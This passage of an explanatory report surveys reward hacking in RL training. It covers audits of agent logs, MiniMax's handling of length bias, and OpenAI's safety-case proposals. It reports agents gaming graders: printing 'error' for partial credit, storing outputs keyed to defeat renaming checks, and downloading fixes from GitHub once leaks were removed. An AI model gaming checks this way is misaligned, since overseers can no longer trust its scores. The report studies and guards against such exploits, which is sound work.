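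| Solution left within reach | The repository's history contains the fix | 14 |
| Poorly designed reward | The reward grows with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Stored answers | A table of outputs for the public test programs | 2 |

To find these faults, Zarov and colleagues audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They searched the logs for suspicious commands, such as reading the grader's files, and for clusters of sessions with identical scores. For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the submitted work and checked what it did. In one environment, where agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly programs, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly 28.74 points. An agent could earn that score, 75% of the best honest result, by printing "error" for every program.

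Someone could have found that fault before the run, without a trained policy, by submitting a program that always prints "error" and checking whether it scored close to zero. Zarov and colleagues now recommend testing every grader with such trivial programs. They also simulated a program that guesses at random on a set of cryptography tests and found that it would earn about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a genuine partial solution. Reward models can be tested in the same way by scoring worthless responses. A response that only repeats the prompt would have been a good test for the 27-billion-parameter reward model that Bukharin and colleagues attacked.

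Other exploits took more skill. In one environment, agents had to write a C compiler, and the grader tested it partly on programs they could see. To catch stored answers, the grader also used copies of these programs with different names and spacing. One agent ran an existing compiler on the visible programs and saved the outputs under keys that ignored names and spacing. Its table matched all 518 altered copies and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. The environment's designers had anticipated stored answers but not this version. A pilot run with a weaker policy probably wouldn't have found it either.

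When developers fixed one fault, the policy often exploited another. After they removed the solutions from the repository history in the OpenSWE environment, the policy downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions averaged 0.58 points, compared with 0.05 for the others. Lyu and colleagues also blocked one exploit and saw another replace it. Auditors therefore need to repeat the inspection after each repair.

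The logs are good evidence that these exploits occurred and earned reward. The paper's broader conclusion, that the policy is the most thorough auditor, is less well supported. Zarov and colleagues say that many kinds of fault were first found in the agents' sessions and not in code review, but they give no count. They also didn't train a second model without the fixes, so it is unclear how much the exploits would have changed the final policy.

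### What developers disclose about checks on reward models

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, describes checks on a learned reward model. The reward model is a language model that writes out its judgment. On questions with a known answer, it decides whether a response matches that answer. MiniMax first compared the model's verdicts with human labels, focusing on cases that simple rules handle badly. It then had the reward model choose one of N responses to each question, and compared the accuracy of these choices with the share of questions on which at least one of the N was correct, which is the accuracy a perfect judge would reach.

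For open-ended tasks, the reward was −1, 0 or 1, depending on whether the response was worse than, similar to or better than a reference answer. MiniMax again built a test set from human judgments and refined the scoring criteria and prompt to improve accuracy and reduce bias. It found that its reward models preferred longer responses to shorter ones that may have been better. It tried to reduce this bias with more varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the reward model's architecture. But according to *MiniMax-M1*, offline evaluation and mitigation "frequently failed to prevent length bias during RL training".

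MiniMax therefore monitored the policy during training and recalibrated the reward model if responses grew longer without better results or deeper reasoning. It also limited the influence of extreme rewards. The developers knew that the reward model favored longer responses, but *MiniMax-M1* doesn't make clear whether they first measured this bias before or after seeing responses lengthen in training. It also gives no figures for the size of the bias, how much responses lengthened or how often the reward model was recalibrated. The account is good evidence that the offline measures weren't enough for MiniMax, but it doesn't show whether the checks missed the bias or MiniMax found it and failed to remove it.

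Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, from August 2026, reports that OpenAI was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, and working to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in rewards and graders. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposed guidelines include checking training datasets with AI agents and by hand, and tuning graders to penalize attempts to exploit the environment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI calls these guidelines initial and says it is still working towards full safety cases.

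Some developers may assign too few people to this work. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) make this claim about Chinese AI companies in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, based on conversations with employees. They plan to audit environments for such companies, so they have a stake in this claim. They also say two thirds of the environments released by the Chinese company Xiaomi leaked information through their Git logs. Zarov and colleagues found the finished implementation on the main branch in 519 of 2,698 Xiaomi coding tasks (about 19%). The two figures probably count different kinds of leak.
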